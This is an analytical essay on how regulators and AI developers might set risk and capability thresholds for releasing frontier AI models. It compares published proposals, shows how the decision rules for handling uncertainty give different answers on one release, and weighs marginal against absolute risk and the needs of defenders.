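A regulator could avoid these calculations by copying a limit from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have done this. Others looked at the risks people already take, such as driving, and only a few systematically compared costs with benefits.

Copying an existing limit doesn't settle which level to choose, because the limits differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable under a British limit on transporting dangerous substances. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. A likelihood that is acceptable under the British limit is thus 1,000 times higher than one that is unacceptable under the Swiss limit. Some of the gap may reflect how much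 activity each limit covers, but an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any level it preferred.

Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

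### Limits and tiers proposed for AI

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) described it as unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Several groups had already described methods for setting them, and another did so in 2026. A few have given numbers, mostly as illustrations.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They criticize companies for mostly asking whether a catastrophe is possible and neglecting how likely it is, which can make a capability threshold too strict. But they would let a company keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own risk estimate, if the ability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Estimates of bioterrorism risk are so uncertain that a company could nearly always claim to distrust them. It would help to require,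 as Koessler and colleagues also suggest, that a company notify its board or a regulator when its estimate exceeds the risk threshold. The board or regulator might have the power to veto the release.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) ties the limit more closely to daily decisions. It starts with a risk tolerance, a probability and severity of harm that the developer promises not to exceed. It then pairs a key risk indicator, such as a test score, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Any two of the three determine the third. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

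Suppose a model with such a score would create an 8% yearly chance of that damage without safeguards. Safeguards would have to remove seven-eighths of the risk to meet the 1% tolerance. If the best available safeguards remove only 60%, the risk stays at 3.2%, and Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development. With those safeguards, the developer could release only models whose unprotected risk is 2.5% or less. Campos and colleagues expect this situation to be typical, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and the main thing developers can control is how capable their models are.

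Another of their examples allows a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This tolerance is meant to be the total risk society accepts from AI systems. If ten developers each used the full 10%, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 65% a year. Someone would therefore have to divide the tolerance among the developers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance.

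Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose limits that don't depend on a probability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is "substantially more useful" for planning and carrying out malicious acts than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. "Substantial" means more than detectable. A 10% improvement in the accuracy of people's answers, for example, might be measurable but not substantial, and should lead to more testing. They don't want to penalize developers for running tests sensitive enough to find small effects. They also recommend a margin of safety, especially for models with open weights, and suggest setting the limit halfway to the level of a human expert.

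Raman and colleagues treat intolerable risks as absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this view to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applies the absolute rule only at the company's highest threshold and weighs risks against benefits below that. Even an absolute rule doesn't remove the need for a probability. Someone who would never help kill thousands of people still has to decide whether to take an action that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone else do it.

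Caputo and colleagues would sort models into tiers by expected harm, perhaps labelled acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might not be. If the cut-offs follow expected harm, the serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. A pandemic would be millions of times worse than a minor harm, so its cut-off would have to be far below 1%. For risks that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues would define the tiers by representative scenarios, or by capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

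### A dollar limit for cyberattacks

The most detailed proposal of 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues), would set a minimum standard for every company, with expected harm as the common unit. It adds up the harm that AI causes through each kind of attack and multiplies the total by a figure for how exposed the model is. That figure is 1 for open access to a hosted model, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for published weights.

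One analysis of cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year, and compares this with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from the California and New York laws. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The analysis estimates that only use inside the company clearly meets that standard, though access for vetted customers might.

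Anterola and colleagues chose most of these inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They rely only on the conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. The $1 billion benchmark is also questionable, because the state laws apply it to a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, which is too small a change to observe when estimates of the total differ tenfold.

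Anterola and colleagues propose a practical trigger that doesn't rely on the dollar figures. A developer must add safeguards once its model's success rate on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, is above zero. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while no model from before 2026 had succeeded. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the method they name, though, a single success already puts it above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the result could still depend on luck. The rule would need a minimum success rate or many more attempts.

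They didn't produce a number for biology. Most existing tests measure help with planning, and no accepted tests cover what AI adds to turning a pathogen into a usable weapon or spreading it. They also warn against estimating an attack's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of the steps in a single route, because attackers may have alternatives. If an attacker can try to obtain a pathogen in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of obtaining it is 19%.

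### Four rules applied to one release

None of these proposals removes the uncertainty about p, so a decision-maker also needs a rule for handling it. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that might help criminals disable a power grid, which would cause $10 billion in harm. Delay would again cost $200 million and have a 50% chance of averting the harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 4%. The company asks ten experts how likely the attack is. Five say 0.1%, four say 1% and one says 10%. In a test of the relevant skills, the model scores 46 points, give or take 6, against a capability threshold of 50.

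| Rule | What the company compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value over the range | The average estimate, 1.45%, with 4% | Release |
| Safety margin | Three times the average, 4.35%, with 4% | Delay |
| Worst case | The highest credible estimate, 10%, with 4% | Delay |
| "Cannot rule out" counts as crossed | The top of the score's range, 52, with 50 | Add safeguards, and delay if they can't work on open weights |

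Averaging uses all the estimates and is the right rule for someone who trusts the weights and cares only about the average outcome. But the result may depend on very few people. The one expert who said 10% accounts for more than two-thirds of the average, which would be 0.5% without that expert. Using the median or a "best guess" would give the high estimate almost no weight, although most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that it is right.

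A safety margin allows for error in the estimate, but its size can change the decision. The company would release the model if the factor were two instead of three. Caputo and colleagues would match the margin to the likely measurement error and enlarge it for the higher tiers. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers could test whether the upper end of the confidence interval, and not only the average, is below the limit. In Hong's laboratory trial, the estimated uplift for the core tasks was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the limit were a doubling, the estimate would be below it but the upper end would exceed it, and Raman and colleagues would call for a larger study. Testing the upper end works for a laboratory result but less well for the whole risk. The top of the range for a bioterrorist epidemic was about 27 times the central estimate, so a margin that covered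 it would allow the release only of models whose estimated risk was at most about 1/27 of the limit.

Worst-case reasoning can favor the riskier choice if it ignores probability altogether. The worst outcome of releasing the model is $10 billion of harm. The worst outcome of delaying is $10.2 billion, because the delay might fail to prevent that harm and would itself cost $200 million. A company that compared only the worst outcomes would release the model. The table therefore uses the highest credible probability. This gives great power to whoever decides which experts are credible, since a company could exclude the pessimistic expert and a critic could always find another.

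The fourth rule needs neither a probability nor a price. OpenAI followed it when it added safeguards to models it couldn't show were below its thresholds. The rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since a more precise test might have shown that the model was clearly below 50. However, it only works if the threshold is worded so that developers could show a model hasn't crossed it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons at the time, many existing models already gave "significant help". If a threshold worded that loosely counts as crossed whenever there is doubt, every capable model will cross it, and it will no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

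The rules give different answers about the release, but all the evidence supports doing a study first. A $2 million study with the same 50% chance of averting the harm is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.04%, and even the lowest expert estimate was 0.1%. If the study shows that the pessimist was wrong, the average falls to 0.5%, three times the average is 1.5%, and the highest estimate is 1%, so the first three rules all allow release. If three of the experts who said 1% instead raise their estimates to 10% because of the study, the average rises to 4.15% and all three rules call for delay.

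It therefore seems reasonable to use different rules for different decisions. Doubt about the probability should be enough to justify a study, and usually to add low-cost safeguards. The average estimate may be an adequate guide to releasing a hosted model if the developer has a tested way to withdraw it. A safety margin makes more sense for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if the estimate proves too low.

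### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Critics of precaution can object that the trigger formula would let anyone block any release by imagining a bad enough catastrophe. If the cost of ending civilisation is set at $10,000 trillion, the formula justifies a $200 million delay even at a probability of 1 in 25 million, which nobody can tell from zero. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

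Part of the answer is that a delay also has a tiny chance of causing vast harm, since the withheld model might have helped to stop a pandemic. If there is no evidence for either possibility, they give equally good reasons to release and to delay, and the company should decide on other grounds. The chance q also becomes doubtful in far-fetched cases, since nobody knows whether a delay would prevent a disaster whose mechanism nobody can describe. The courts impose a similar limit when they require a regulator to have a more-than-theoretical basis for ordering chemical tests.

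Ignoring any probability below a cut-off, say 1 in a million, would be simpler, but the cut-off has to apply to the total probability across scenarios. Otherwise, a company could divide a risk into scenarios that each fall below it. A thousand separate scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, add up to about 1 in 2,000. The cut-off also should not excuse a company from examining a scenario that its own tests support.

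The objection is also weaker for the risks that developers study. The central estimates of the annual probability of a bioterrorist epidemic are between 0.1% and about 1%. Those figures may be badly wrong, but governments and insurers routinely act on probabilities of that size.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Researchers still disagree about whether to limit the risk a release adds or the total risk, partly because the baseline for added risk can gradually rise. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and think it is especially dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models that make up the baseline. Koessler and colleagues worry that developers will also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then act recklessly because it assumed the others would.

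An absolute limit stops risk from creeping up, but it can block a model that adds almost no risk. Suppose that existing technology already causes 200 expected deaths a year from some kind of attack and the law allows 150. A new model that adds half an expected death would be illegal, and so would every later model, although banning them all would still leave at least 200 expected deaths a year. Cybercrime, for example, causes losses of around $500 billion a year, so any absolute limit low enough to sound safe would have been exceeded before the first chatbot was released.

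A model that seems to duplicate an existing one may still add risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or better known. Raman and colleagues also say that an unsolved risk elsewhere does not justify accepting a similar one.

A running total combines some of the advantages of both approaches. A regulator could limit, in absolute numbers, the expected deaths that each release adds and the total that all releases have added since a fixed date. With limits of 50 expected deaths a year for one release and 100 for all of them, three releases that each add 40 would pass the individual limit, but the third would take the total to 120 and could not go ahead. Companies that release first would use up the allowance, which rewards speed, unless the regulator shares it out in advance. Once the allowance is gone, the regulator would have to exempt models that add very little or face the same complaint about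 harmless models, and enough small exemptions would add up. The arrangement also assumes that someone can measure additions of 40 deaths, and estimates for bioterrorism are far too imprecise for that. A fixed baseline for capability tests, like the one OpenAI uses, limits the gradual increase in risk less completely but requires much less measurement.

### Context and the needs of defenders

Another objection to thresholds, though a weak one, is that misuse depends more on the people and the setting than on the model. Anterola and colleagues, for example, find that the same model may be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable when sold to the public. But the developer decides who gets access and on what terms, which is the most important part of the setting.

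Developers lack some of the information needed to estimate the probability of misuse. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to find out what malicious groups intend and how well they use AI. They also suggest that developers reassess a model when the threat changes, for example when a skilled new group appears or someone publishes a way around the safeguards. Raman and colleagues set a strict threshold because nobody has reliable estimates of novices' chance of obtaining weapons materials. They accept that giving novices knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if that chance were close to zero.

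Restrictions also keep useful tools from defenders. A model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them, so a limit based only on attacks overstates the harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their $68 billion figure has this fault. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced. Preventing half of that part would reduce the total to about $43 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of their range, the remainder would be $3.7 billion, still above their benchmark. Defensive AI would change the conclusion only if it also worked against the skilled attackers.

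The balance differs between fields. Software companies can often issue a repair quickly and cheaply, while new physical defences against a pathogen take longer and cost more. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be right to draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction and to use a more flexible approach for cyberattacks. Even in software, attackers can exploit a flaw until the system's owner installs the repair. A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a hosted model before the public does. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to hold them back until defenders have had time to make their repairs.
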